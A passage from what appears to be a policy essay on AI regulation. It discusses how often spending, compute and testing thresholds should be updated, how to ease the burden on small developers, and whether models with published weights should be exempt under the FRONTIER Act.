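Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes, since companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Tests need the most changes. Vanschoren would update safety benchmarks every six months, as has been proposed for capability benchmarks, and replace them as better methods appear. Frequent updates are easier to accept if a test only lifts or confirms existing controls, because a company then knows the worst case before training begins. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.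 Such thresholds are easier to defend when someone can correct them on a schedule.

### Small developers and open weights

High thresholds for compute or spending exempt most small developers. Testing requirements burden them more, because a thorough evaluation costs about the same whether the company has 20 employees or 20,000. Vanschoren recommends shared testing facilities and free, easy-to-use benchmarks. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter tiers, such as requiring a small company to report certain facts without running the full evaluations. They also suggest exempting some groups entirely.

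They would consider exempting developers that publish their models' weights, among other groups. They think current open models are clearly beneficial on balance, but want lawmakers to be able to withdraw the exemption. The government would have to show that open models materially increase a specific risk, that milder restrictions would not be enough, and that the new rule is narrow.

That burden of proof makes sense given the benefits of open models today, but it deals poorly with their risks, because evidence that a published model increases a risk may arrive only after thousands of people have copied it. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting models that have not contributed to a particular risk after months of use, which suits hosted models better than open ones.

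Company size is also a poor guide here. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up could spend $2 billion on a model and give it away, yet stay outside the "large" tier if its revenue over three years was no more than $50 million. The bill does list releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Extending a similar duty to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, would require testing before the weights are released, which cannot be undone. Developers of small models could still release them without this testing, even if a model had learned a dangerous skill from a larger one.
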